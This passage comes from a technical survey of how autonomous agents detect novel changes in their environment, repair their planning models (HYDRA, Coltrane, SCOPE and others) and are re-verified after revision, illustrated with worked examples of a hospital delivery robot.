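Poor test design can make a detector look better than it is. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) puts a fifth of the samples from its "unknown" classes in the validation set and the rest in the test set, so anyone who tunes a detector on the validation set has already seen the classes in the test set. Scheirer, in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, recommends validating on novelties that do not occur in the test. A detector can also appear to detect a change when none has occurred. Of the fifteen detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared, eight separated the later part of a normal run from the earlier part because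 their scores drifted over time. Comparing each score with one from the same moment in an unchanged run removes this effect.

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones, although researchers have tested this mainly on images. In *Open Horizons* (2025), replacing the ResNet-50 image model with the stronger CLIP greatly improved a simple rejection score. With the threshold set to reject 95% of unknown images, the share of known images wrongly rejected fell from 85% to 38%. A robot that failed to recognise 38% of familiar objects would still be hard to use. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) found that a stronger model can be worse at rejecting unknowns that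 resemble a known class, because it may accept them with high confidence.

Zollicoffer and colleagues detect changes without a tuned threshold. They compare two predictions from an agent's world model, one made with the current image and one without it, and raise an alarm when the predictions differ by more than a limit calculated from the same model. In four Atari games, this method had false-alarm rates of 1% or less, against 17% to 43% for an earlier CUSUM-based detector that they had tuned for each game. In several simulated robot tasks, the earlier detector responded sooner but raised many more false alarms.

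Even without the threshold, the detector still depended on the agent's training. In one grid, the agent had always approached a door from the same side, so the detector flagged the back of the door as new, although it had been there all along. The researchers knew which view the agent had missed, so they could train it from both sides, which raised accuracy in that test from 49% to 91%.

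## Choosing a response and repairing the agent's model

After an alarm, an agent can carry on, stop somewhere safe, ask a person, explore, or repair its model. The best choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much harm a wrong model could do, and how long the agent can wait.

Suppose that something in the hospital changes before one delivery in 1,000. The robot's detector raises an alarm on 90% of deliveries after a change and on 1% of deliveries without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first alarm is real are

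(0.001 × 0.9) : (0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 : 11,

which is a probability of about 8%. Suppose also that carrying on after a real change causes a collision 5% of the time, and that the hospital considers a collision as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay. The expected cost of carrying on is then 0.08 × 0.05 × 1,000, or about 4 minutes. If a porter takes 6 minutes to arrive, the robot should carry on. If the next delivery also triggers an alarm, and false alarms are independent, the probability of a real change rises to 89% and the expected cost to about 45 minutes, so the robot should call the porter. If a collision were ten times as bad, it should call after the first alarm.

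| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | It takes no time, and the alarm may be false | The agent keeps acting on a model that may be wrong |
| Stop safely | It limits the harm when the agent cannot judge the danger | The task has to wait, and the agent needs a safe place to stop |
| Ask a person | A person may recognise a change that the model cannot express | Someone must be available and have time to understand the problem |
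| Explore | The agent gets evidence that it would not get by waiting | The test itself may cause harm |
| Repair the model | Every later task can benefit | A wrong repair affects every later task, and nobody has verified the new model |

An agent with a second or two to act can realistically only carry on or stop. Asking a person for help is useless in that time, as in Tempe, where the car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The hospital robot can usually wait for help, unless the medicine is urgent.

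Repairing the model makes sense only if the change in the environment will last. After a single surprise, an agent can keep its model and replan from the current state. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called HYDRA that does this in a Minecraft-like game. When a tree yields less wood than expected, HYDRA replans without repairing its model, because the yield varies at random. In a version of the game Angry Birds, HYDRA repairs its model only after its predictions have been poor for more than three episodes in a row.

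An agent can be right to carry on as before even after a real and lasting change. When Mohan and colleagues raised gravity from 9.81 to 20 m/s² in a cart-pole task, HYDRA attempted no repair, and its performance did not fall significantly.

### Searching for a small change to a planning model

HYDRA plans in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can describe events and continuous processes outside the agent's control, such as a bird's flight after it leaves a slingshot. Its repair method looks for a small change that brings the model's predictions back in line with what happened:

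1. Simulate the last plan with the current model and compare each predicted state with the observed one.
2. If the difference exceeds a threshold, begin a search with an empty repair.
3. Take the most promising repair so far and create new candidates by adding one small change to it, such as 1 kg more for the cart.
4. Simulate the same plan with each candidate model and measure the difference again.
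5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a candidate brings the difference below the threshold.

The measure of difference is an inconsistency score,

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ ‖oᵢ − pᵢ‖,

where oᵢ is the observed state at step i, pᵢ is the predicted state, and n is the number of steps. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, because small errors build up over time. The search ranks each repair by a weighted sum of its score and the number of changes it contains, which favours short repairs.

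The designer chooses which quantities the search may alter and the size of each step. For the cart-pole, these quantities include the masses of the cart and the pole, the pole's length, gravity, and the force of a push. Trying every combination takes time, so a "focused" version alters only one quantity per repair. When the cart became heavier, the full search took 19 seconds to find an adequate repair and the focused search took 1.34 seconds on average. The focused version assumes that only one quantity has changed.

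Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in three simulated domains. In the cart-pole task, they compared it with the same planner without repair and with DQN, a standard learning algorithm that continued to train after the change.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The cart becomes 10 times heavier | HYDRA fell to about 40% of the maximum score and returned to about 100% in as few as 6 episodes. DQN fell to about 20% and had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes |
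| Pushes become twice as strong | HYDRA returned to a perfect score within a couple of episodes. The planner without repair never recovered |
| Gravity increases in Angry Birds | HYDRA recovered by the 28th episode, 21 episodes after the change, but the time varied greatly between trials |
| Trees yield two to five times as much wood in the Minecraft-like game | HYDRA corrected its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed fewer actions |

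The last result shows that repair can help an agent take advantage of a change as well as recover from one. But the researchers selected changes they expected the method to handle, and each trial contained one lasting change that began between episodes. The tests are therefore good evidence that HYDRA can quickly correct a quantity on its list, but they provide little evidence about how it handles changes outside the list.

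Every repair in the table changes a parameter. A hospital robot using the same method could raise its travel time for corridor c2 from 10 to 12 seconds after the cleaners mop the floor. Its predictions would be accurate again, although its model would still have no term for the water. If the model used one travel time for all corridors, the repair would make its predictions for dry corridors less accurate.

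HYDRA can also adapt without changing its model. In one Angry Birds level, hitting the lower pig first brought down a platform, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA moved the failed task to the end of its list and aimed at the upper pig first. It then won some games, while a version that kept the original order won none. Its success rate did not fully recover, because the new first shot was harder and hit only about half the time.

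### A worked repair

A simplified cart-pole that moves along one line shows how a search can choose between two repairs. The agent's model has a cart of mass M = 1 kg and a push of force F = 10 N. The pole is light, so just after a push the cart should accelerate at about

F/M = 10/1 = 10 m/s².

The agent pushes the cart and observes an acceleration of only 1 m/s². Making the cart 9 kg heavier would explain this, because 10 N / 10 kg = 1 m/s². Making the push 9 N weaker would explain it equally well, because 1 N / 1 kg = 1 m/s². HYDRA changes these quantities in steps of 1 kg and 1 N, so both repairs take nine steps. The agent therefore cannot use fit or repair size to choose between them.

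To tell a change in the cart's mass from a change in the push force, the agent needs an observation that the two affect differently. It can let the pole lean by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, without pushing the cart. As a 0.1 kg pole begins to fall, it pushes the cart the other way with a force of about 0.07 N, which moves a light cart much more than a heavy one.

| | Acceleration after a push | Acceleration with no push and a leaning pole |
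|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 m/s² | 0.007 m/s² |
| Original model | 10 m/s² | 0.07 m/s² |
| Cart 9 kg heavier | 1 m/s² | 0.007 m/s² |
| Push 9 N weaker | 1 m/s² | 0.07 m/s² |

The agent chooses the repair that makes the cart heavier because it fits both observations. After 0.3 seconds without a push, however, the two repairs predict cart positions only about 3 mm apart, so a noisy sensor might not distinguish them.

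HYDRA compares positions and angles over a whole episode, which normally includes many pushes and pole angles. In the test with the heavier cart, one of its repairs added exactly 9 kg and changed nothing else. This lowered the inconsistency score to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. A designer can read such a repair and judge whether it is plausible, which is much harder with a change to thousands of weights in a neural network.

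### Rewriting the rules of the model

Some changes require a new rule in the agent's model rather than a new value for an existing number. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) is designed to characterise many types of change from the few observations available just after they occur. Holder and colleagues describe it as using probabilistic program synthesis to find minimal changes to its model of the domain. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, so repeated runs produce a range of outcomes with different frequencies. Synthesis means that another program writes or edits that code.

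Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the size of an edit against how well it fits the observations. Suppose the hospital robot's program gives the lift a 10% chance of being late, and the robot is considering an edit that raises this to 80%. The designer assigns this edit a prior probability of one in 1,000. After three late arrivals in a row, the original program scores 0.1³ = 0.001 and the edited one scores 0.001 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.0005, so the robot keeps the original. After a fourth, the scores are 0.0001 and 0.0004, and the robot adopts the edit. A more complicated edit, such as one that raises the chance only during visiting hours, would have a lower prior and need more evidence.

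Coltrane then adapts its planner to the new model. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and spends more time on those that turn out well. The search relies on rules of thumb about which positions are good, and these can become wrong when the game's rules change. If rents on cheap Monopoly properties tripled, a planner that undervalued those properties might never examine the best purchases, even with a correct model. Coltrane therefore looks for new rules of thumb and new weights for the features of a position. Its developers demonstrated it on Monopoly and on ViZDoom, a test environment built from the shooting game Doom.

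Program synthesis can make a wider range of repairs than a search over a fixed list of numbers because its edits can add or replace rules. The rules it can write still depend on the building blocks its designers supply.

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) describe an agent in *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds*. According to Holder and colleagues, it combines symbolic planning, counterfactual reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision, and starts to adapt when the world violates its planner's expectations. The main tests used PolyCraft, the Minecraft-like world that also contains HYDRA's wood-gathering task.

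Counterfactual reasoning and reinforcement learning can complement each other. Suppose a tree stops yielding wood when the agent hits it. The agent can use counterfactual reasoning to work out what would have happened if something had been different, such as if it had been holding an axe. This may suggest a plan it can try at once. If no such plan works, the agent can use reinforcement learning to find a sequence of actions by trial and error. It can then represent a sequence that reliably produces wood as a new operator, which is a planner's description of an action's preconditions and effects.

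### Discovering new operators through curiosity

Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, describe how a robot can discover operators when its plan fails and it cannot find another. In one of their simulated tests, a robot arm has to put a can in a bin, but a locked door now blocks the way. The arm must first touch a sensor to unlock the door and then push it open. The method works as follows:

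1. Record which action failed and stop the planner from using it in the same way.
2. Explore with reinforcement learning, giving the robot a reward for reaching states that it predicted badly.
3. Whenever a symbolic fact changes, turn the change into a candidate operator. The facts that changed become its effects, and the facts that held beforehand become its preconditions.
4. Merge candidates that have the same effects, dropping any precondition that was not present every time.
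5. Generalise from particular objects, so that an operator for picking up an apple becomes one for picking up any object.
6. Plan with these candidates and reward the robot for making the changes in the plan.
7. Repeat until the robot succeeds often enough, then store what it has learned as a new operator.

The reward in step 2 is the squared prediction error,

‖ŝ − s‖²,

where ŝ is the state that a neural network predicted and s is the state that followed. As the network learns to predict a state, the reward for visiting it falls and the robot moves on to less familiar ones.

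Step 5 lets the robot plan with actions it has never tried, so some of its plans are wrong. If rewards improve over several episodes, the program lowers the cost of the operators in its current plan by about 5%. Otherwise it raises their cost, and the planner gradually chooses other plans.

Lorang and colleagues tested the method on five changes, including the locked door, an obstacle and a light that went out. They trained each agent until it succeeded 80% of the time or had taken 500,000 steps, and repeated each test ten times. Reinforcement learning without a planner never succeeded. The new method had a higher final success rate than three other hybrids of planning and learning on all five changes, and adapted fastest on four. HyGOAL, the most recent of the three, was faster on the locked door, because the new method cannot plan to unlock a door until the robot has unlocked it once by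 chance. Overall, the new method converged 20% faster than HyGOAL.

The two kinds of reward compensate for each other's weaknesses. With curiosity alone, the robot explored too much when the light was out, because its sensor gave the same reading until the robot switched the light back on. With rewards from plans alone, the robot struggled with the obstacle, because its symbolic facts included too little information about the obstacle to produce useful operators.

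The method adds actions to the vocabulary but keeps the original objects and predicates. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), one of the other hybrids, also starts with finite lists of objects and predicates. In the hospital, the robot might learn a slow-driving operator that gets it through c2 when the floor is wet. Without a predicate for wet floors, it could not write the precondition for choosing that operator over the normal one, so it would have to try the normal move and fail before switching.

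### Adding symbols across a stream of tasks

*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to extend an agent's symbolic description while the agent works. The model first lists the objects in view, with their properties and relations, and writes a plan. A conventional program then checks each step of the plan against the description and reports any missing precondition. If the plan passes, the agent carries it out in a simulator, which reports failures, such as when the agent cannot reach an object. The model uses both kinds of report to correct the description and the plan.

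One agent's memory records which facts were missing when each action failed and which earlier action usually helped. An entry gains weight only if using it removes the same failure or lets the plan get further before failing. With this memory, the agent averaged 2.2 plan revisions in VirtualHome, a simulated household, compared with 6.5 when the memory held raw records of past attempts.

Zhan and colleagues tested SCOPE in VirtualHome and in ALFRED, another set of simulated household tasks. In the "open-ended" tests, the agent worked through three groups of tasks, each with an action missing from its initial description, and kept its memory throughout. They compared SCOPE with VILA, in which a vision-language model plans alone; ISR-LLM, in which a checker returns errors to the model; and NESYC, which uses a classical planner. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method completed.

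| Test | VILA | ISR-LLM | NESYC | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, simple scenes, no changes | 55.4 | 65.8 | 90.1 | 88.2 |
| VirtualHome, simple scenes, open-ended | 47.8 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 87.6 |
| VirtualHome, complex scenes, open-ended | 38.1 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| ALFRED, simple scenes, open-ended | 44.3 | 61.8 | 50.1 | 80.8 |

NESYC did best when nothing changed but lost more than 30 points when tasks required unfamiliar actions. SCOPE lost less than one point in the same scenes. The paper's introduction reports a much smaller average advantage for SCOPE over NESYC in open-ended tests, 11.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. All four methods used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

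SCOPE adds symbols that are new to the agent but not to its designers. The researchers wrote a complete list of actions and predicates for each simulator and then withheld some of the actions. This tests whether an agent can fill gaps in a description when a complete one exists, but not whether it can handle a case like the wet floor, where nobody has written a predicate and no simulator reports the cause of a failure. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is harder to get in the real world, where a robot has to work out from its sensors why an action failed.

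The added symbols can also be wrong. Of the task-related facts that SCOPE produced, 3.7% in VirtualHome and 5.5% in ALFRED did not match the simulator's true state. Without the memory and the feedback from checking and execution, the figures were 14.0% and 16.3%. SCOPE missed facts more often than it invented them, and even in simple scenes it found only about two-thirds of the facts that mattered to the task.

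### Repairs that fit too little evidence

A repair can match everything an agent has seen and still be wrong. Suppose the hospital robot speeds up half as fast as its model predicts. Its load may have doubled its mass from 50 to 100 kg, or its motor may have lost half its force. If its brakes provide 100 N, its stopping distance from a speed v = 1 m/s is

Mv²/(2F) = 50/200 = 0.25 m

with the weak motor, and 0.5 m with the heavy load. A robot that wrongly blames the motor will hit a bed 0.4 m away. Until it has tested its brakes, it should keep both repairs and allow for the longer distance.

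HYDRA's search makes this mistake more likely because it stops once it finds a repair below the threshold, even if others would fit equally well. When Mohan and colleagues made pushes four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong repair after one episode. It corrected itself over the next few episodes, and because this was a simulation, the mistake only lowered its score. Stopping a robot at the first sign of trouble reduces the risk of harm, but it also gives the robot less evidence for choosing a repair.

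An agent also needs a limit on its repair attempts. At a gravity of 80 m/s², the cart-pole became uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept trying to repair its model although no repair could have helped. After a few failed repairs, a robot should stop or ask a person.

### Exploring without causing harm

Exploration carries little risk in most of these tests. HYDRA fires a bird at unknown objects in Angry Birds and picks them up in the Minecraft-like game. A hospital robot that treated unknown objects this way would soon hurt someone or break something.

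Curiosity increases the danger, because it rewards the robot for reaching states that its model predicts badly, where it is least able to foresee harm. Lorang and colleagues also report that their robot still needs tens of thousands of training steps to adapt. That much trial and error is acceptable in a simulator, where the robot can restart after every failure, but not in a hospital corridor, where a failure could injure a patient.

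Training in a simulator first helps only if the simulator includes the change. The robot cannot learn to cross a wet floor in a simulator that has none. On the real floor, a designer can restrict the robot to actions it can undo, such as entering an empty corridor slowly and backing out. Halving its speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter, so a slow first attempt provides evidence at much less risk. If even that is too dangerous, the robot should ask someone who can see the floor.

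### Forgetting what used to work

Neural networks can lose old skills abruptly when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Holder and colleagues describe two common remedies. One limits changes to what the network has already learned, and the other mixes examples from old tasks into the new training.

The experiments on repair provide little evidence about forgetting. Lorang and colleagues reset their agents after each change, and Mohan and colleagues reset theirs after each trial. SCOPE keeps its memory, and the share of its actions that succeeded rose by 14.4% over one stream of tasks. But each group of tasks appeared only once, so the test did not show whether the agent could still do the first group after learning the third.

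An explicit model makes forgetting easier to prevent, because repairing one rule leaves the others unchanged. The old value of a repaired parameter is still lost unless the agent stores it. When the floor of c2 dries, a robot that has overwritten 10 seconds with 12 has to detect a second change and search for another repair. If it has kept both versions of the model, it can compare their predictions with its next few trips and return to the old one. It won't know which version applies on the first of those trips, so it should allow for the longer time and the more slippery floor.

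## Verifying an agent again after it has changed its model

When an agent repairs its model, it starts acting on a model that nobody has verified. The earlier proof applies to the new model only if the repair left everything the proof relied on unchanged. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, assume that engineers must verify an agent again whenever its plans change. They suggest an exception for a newly learned action that achieves all or part of what the failing action was meant to do, but leave the exact conditions for later work. An action that achieves only part of this needs care, because a later step in the plan may depend on the missing part.

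### Finding the properties that a revision affects

Engineers can store, with each proof, a list of the actions, parameters and assumptions it used, and search these lists after a revision. Suppose the hospital robot signals an automatic door between c1 and c2 and waits 5 seconds for it to open. An attempt fails with probability 0.1, and the robot makes up to two. The engineers have verified three properties:

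| Property | What the proof uses | If the failure rate changes | If the number of tries changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never starts a move into a corridor it believes is blocked | The guard on the plan | Still proved | Still proved, if the guard stays |
| It gets through the door with a probability of at least 0.99 | Failure rate, number of tries | Check again | Check again |
| It gets through or gives up within 45 seconds | Number of tries, time per try | Still proved | Check again |

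The last row shows that a repair can break a property that the change in the world did not affect.

Incremental verification automates this search. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) explains that such a method checks the fragment of a program affected by a change and so guarantees that the rest behaves as before. This saves the most time when engineers must update a system while it is running. But the method works only if the change has been identified. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) covers the case where a monitor receives only a stream of actions, some of them new, and has to infer whether a new action plays the same role as a known one. For example, new door software might report "door_released" where the old software reported "door_opens". Properties written for the old software have no clear meaning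 for the new software until the two actions are shown to be equivalent.

A robot can also stop relying on a property until the check has finished. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes KnowBody, a system that revises its estimates of the robot's body. KnowBody suspends every rule that depends on a revised estimate until it has validated the rule again.

### What each kind of check costs

| Method | What it requires | Main cost |
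|---|---|---|
| Check the whole agent again | Time in which the agent can wait | Computation after every revision |
| Check the changed component against its contract | A contract for each component | Engineers must write the contracts and prove that together they imply the system's properties |
| Put new values into a prepared formula | A revision that changes only parameters | Heavy computation before deployment |
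| Let a simple verified controller take over | A safe action that is always available | The agent does less until the check finishes |

A full check can be slow even for a small agent. The cruise-control agent has only four possible perceptions, but in a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis reports that the model checker took 32 minutes and 17 seconds to try every combination. With the assumptions about the driver, it took 8 minutes and 22 seconds.

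A program can repeat the check routinely if it has a suitable model. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a program that keeps a library of plans, each a list of rules. Before every episode, it builds a model from the latest observed parameters and uses the model checker PRISM to test the current plan. If the plan fails, the program tests the others and switches to the one that passes by the largest margin. If none passes, it generates a new plan.

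A compositional check covers less, because engineers who replace a component need only show that the new one meets the same contract. In Dennis's version, a contract lists the component's inputs, the variables it may change, an assumption and a guarantee. If the component receives an input while the assumption holds, it must eventually produce an output that satisfies the guarantee, and it must leave all other variables alone. Dennis applies this to a search-and-rescue rover whose route planner guarantees that every route it suggests includes the target location. The proof for a component can still cover fewer cases than its contract. Dennis's contract for the agent that chooses the rover's targets covers any set of locations, but the model checker tested only specific ones.

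In the hospital, the door component's contract could specify a 0.99 chance of getting through and a limit of 45 seconds. Any revision that meets both terms leaves the proofs about deliveries intact. If the robot can achieve only 0.97, the engineers have to weaken the contract and recheck everything that relied on it.

Parametric model checking moves most of the work to before deployment. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, propose it for underwater robots, which have little time or power to spare during a mission. The model checker treats unknown probabilities as symbols and derives a formula for each property, and the robot later fills in the values it has measured. *PRESTO* (2022) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that positions itself, tries to pick a fruit and, if that fails, either starts again or gives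 up. Let a be the probability that positioning succeeds, b the probability that picking succeeds, and r the probability that the robot retries after a failed pick. Its overall chance of success, S, satisfies S = a(b + (1 − b)rS), which gives

S = ab / (1 − ar(1 − b)).

The robot can update S instantly when b changes. But if it learns a new operation, such as moving a leaf out of the way, the formula has no term for it and the engineers must derive a new formula. This limit may matter less at present, because *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (2026) reports that robots in practical use rarely reconfigure anything except parameters while running.

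### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple, verified controller takes over when the machine is about to leave the states from which the simple controller can keep it safe. A shield checks each action and replaces any that could violate a safety property with a safe one, much like the filter for hidden obstacles. Either can protect the robot while a model checker examines a revised plan. At the door, the simple controller could keep the robot in c1 and call a porter.

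The simple controller's proof has assumptions too. Suppose the controller takes over when an obstacle is 0.6 m away, because a robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in 0.5 m. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 0.4 m/s², the robot needs 1.25 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

*Certified Control* argues that a classic run-time monitor or safety controller is not enough for autonomous vehicles. A car is harder to protect than a hospital robot because stopping in traffic can be dangerous and even a simple controller needs the positions of the other vehicles.

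### Recalculating the number of tries

If each attempt at the door fails with probability p, independently of the others, the robot gets through within n tries with probability

1 − pⁿ.

With p = 0.1, two tries give a success probability of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, which just meets the requirement. Suppose the door's motor wears out and p rises to 0.4. Two tries then give 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the robot fails on about one trip in six. Five tries give 0.9898, which is slightly too low, and six give 0.9959. The robot therefore needs six tries, which take up to 30 seconds, within the time limit.

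In practice the robot has to estimate p. Suppose it has made 20 attempts since the change and eight have failed. The best estimate is 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.64. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes how to carry this uncertainty into the result by calculating an interval for each parameter, deriving a formula for the property, and using both to calculate an interval for the property. For the door, 1 − pⁿ always falls as p rises, so the robot needs to evaluate it only at the two ends of the interval for p.

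| Evidence about p | Chance of getting through in six tries | Tries that ensure 0.99 across the interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.4 | 0.996 | 6 | 30 s |
| 8 failures in 20 attempts (0.19 to 0.64) | 0.93 to over 0.999 | 11 | 55 s |
| 20 failures in 50 attempts (0.26 to 0.55) | 0.97 to over 0.999 | 8 | 40 s |

The data from 20 attempts don't show whether six tries are enough. Eleven tries would be enough for any failure rate in the interval, but they would exceed the 45-second limit, so no number of tries can be shown to meet both requirements. After 50 attempts with the same share of failures, eight tries meet both.

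A program that put 0.4 into the formula would have reported that six tries satisfied the requirement. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that such single estimates can differ from the true probabilities by any amount, and experiments with FACT, a tool that produces an interval for the verified property. PRISM's bounds in the plan-library method do not solve this problem, because they cover numerical error in the calculation, not error in the observed parameters.

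The robot could also use experience from before the change. Zhao and colleagues combine new data with a range of prior estimates. Suppose the engineers expected a failure rate between 0.05 and 0.15 and gave that estimate as much weight as 10 to 50 earlier attempts. If two of the next 20 attempts fail, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.14. If eight fail, it widens to between 0.15 and 0.32. Zhao and colleagues treat this widening as a warning that the data conflict with the prior assumptions. The true rate of 0.4 is still above the range because the old experience lowers the estimate. Once the robot has good evidence of a change, it should give that experience much less weight.

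*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) makes such updating continuous. Engineers specify the model's structure before deployment. The program then keeps revising the intervals for the model's parameters and verifying the result.

### Plans that an agent patches for itself

In a BDI agent, a revision may change the plans as well as the numbers. Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, describe an agent that replaces an action when it stops working:

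1. Remove the faulty action from the list of available actions and find every plan that uses it.
2. Work out from the earlier steps in each plan what will be true when the agent reaches that action.
3. Have a classical planner find other actions that lead from there to the plan's intended result.
4. Put those actions into the plan, and run a model checker on the changed plans in the next idle period.

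One example is a Mars rover, which has to stay still at night and can use that time for verification. When the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 fails, the planner sends the rover through waypoint 3 instead. In one mission the rover starts at waypoint 3, so it now drives to waypoint 1, back to 3 and then to 2.

Cardoso and colleagues count a replacement as valid if it achieves the plan's intended result from the same starting conditions. They assume that nothing else changes the world and that the descriptions of the actions are complete and correct. In the example, the descriptions include only the rover's position, so a detour that drained the battery would count as valid.

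Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, let the agent rewrite the descriptions too. It logs the recent outcomes of each action and, after a set number of failures, adopts the outcome with the most support, giving recent entries more weight. In one example, an obstacle between waypoints 0 and 1 diverts the robot to waypoint 3 four times in a row. The agent concludes that its action for reaching waypoint 1 leads to waypoint 3, and adds a move from 3 to 1. In tests on a five-waypoint map, the agent found a patch in three of ten runs when each extra route had a 10% chance of being available, and in nine or ten runs when that chance was at least 50%.

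The patch in the example works, but it sends the robot towards the obstacle on every round and relies on the avoidance software to divert it to waypoint 3. A model checker using the new description would find nothing wrong with this.

Stringer and colleagues have not yet verified the patched plans. They consider their agents' model checker too slow to use when an agent needs a patch quickly. One alternative is to verify before deployment that the agent is safe with any patch up to a certain length. However, they expect this to produce an unwieldy number of states and to force programmers to write plans for events that can never occur.

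### Agents that check their own certification

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that a system checks whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified. They do not expect it to certify itself again. To make this check, the system needs a self model, which describes its components and how they should behave, and a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from its original certification. Dennis and Fisher (2020), in *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, also combine self-awareness with formal verification, by putting the key decisions in a separate symbolic agent.

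Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must send its flight status to its user at least once a second. The self model contains the rule

working(antenna) ⇔ the drone can send ∧ the drone can receive.

When the drone detects damage to its antenna, a monitor reports that the drone cannot send and therefore violates the requirement. However, the rule supports only the weaker conclusion that the drone cannot send or cannot receive. The drone may then discover that only receiving has failed, find another way to continue, or make an emergency landing. The alarm therefore does not prove a violation, but it is a reason to test the antenna.

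If people have to certify a revised system, they need to know which parts of its safety argument the evidence no longer supports. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) converts verification results into evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. One of its case studies is a robot that removes screws and adapts its behaviour when it finds a new type of screw. *Who Improves the Robot?* lists further checks on a proposed update: whether it runs, whether it fixes the cases that failed, and whether the robot can still do its earlier tasks. It adds that even if an update passes these internal checks, an independent evaluation is needed to establish that the robot has improved.

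### A correct proof about the wrong door

The new proof shows that the revised model has the property, not that the model fits the world. Suppose the motor is fine and the door fails to open on 40% of trips because someone has locked it. If the robot makes one attempt on each of 20 trips, it will see about eight failures, just as it would with a worn motor. But a locked door stays locked while the robot retries, so the probability that at least one of six tries succeeds is 0.6, instead of the 0.996 calculated by assuming that attempts are independent.

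More trips of this kind would narrow the interval for p, but even after 1,000 of them the predicted success rate would still be wrong. The robot has to see what happens when it retries after a failed attempt. A retry succeeds 60% of the time if the motor is worn and never if the door is locked. If the robot retries once on each of three failed trips and fails every time, the evidence favours the lock by about 16 to 1, since a worn motor would produce that result with probability 0.4³ = 0.064.

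Even so, a new proof can catch a bad repair, such as the eleven tries that would break the time limit.

### Freezing the certified model or revising it

Every revision to a certified model makes some of the evidence about the agent obsolete, which is one reason to freeze the model. This loss of evidence matters most for rare accidents. If a revised robot has made 200 trips without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is still about 1.5% per trip. To support a limit of one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 trips without a collision. Freezing also prevents the agent from adopting a wrong repair. Where learning from failure is unsafe, as with drones, Stringer and colleagues think a controlled stop would be safer than an attempt to recover.

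The argument for revising the model is that the world changes anyway. A robot that still assumes a failure rate of 0.1 keeps its certificate but now fails at the door on 16% of trips. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification often assumes engineers can identify a finite set of hazards in advance, and that this set stays the same throughout the system's life. If every departure from that set required a new certificate, the robot could spend much of its time out of service.

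For parameters, engineers can avoid much of this conflict by certifying the rule that revises them. Nine tries fit within 45 seconds and meet the 0.99 requirement if p is at most 0.59. The engineers could certify a rule that has the robot make as many tries as the upper end of its interval for p requires, and call a porter if that end is above 0.59. After 20 attempts the upper end is 0.64, so the robot calls a porter, but it can keep trying the door while it waits and record the results. After 50 attempts, eight tries are enough. The rule should also have the robot call a porter when retries fail more often than first attempts, because that suggests a lock.

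Engineers cannot set such a range in advance for an action or predicate that the agent has yet to learn. If a mistake could injure someone, the agent should keep using its certified model, or stop, until people have checked the new one.

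## Testing agents on changes hidden from their designers: the SAIL-ON programme

Before people let an agent revise its own model, they need evidence that it copes with changes nobody prepared it for. Few experiments on detection and repair can provide such evidence, because the researchers who build an agent usually choose the changes too. HYDRA's developers, for example, picked changes they expected it to handle. Such a test can show only that a method works on changes its designers anticipated.

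SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on novelty, had one group create the novelty and another develop the agents. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA criticised evaluations in which "the introduced novelty is created by the researchers developing the solutions". Competitions are more impartial, but according to *Embrace the unexpected*, an article in The Conversation by one of the programme's evaluators, none had yet tested AI on situations its designers could not have foreseen.

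### A firewall between builders and evaluators

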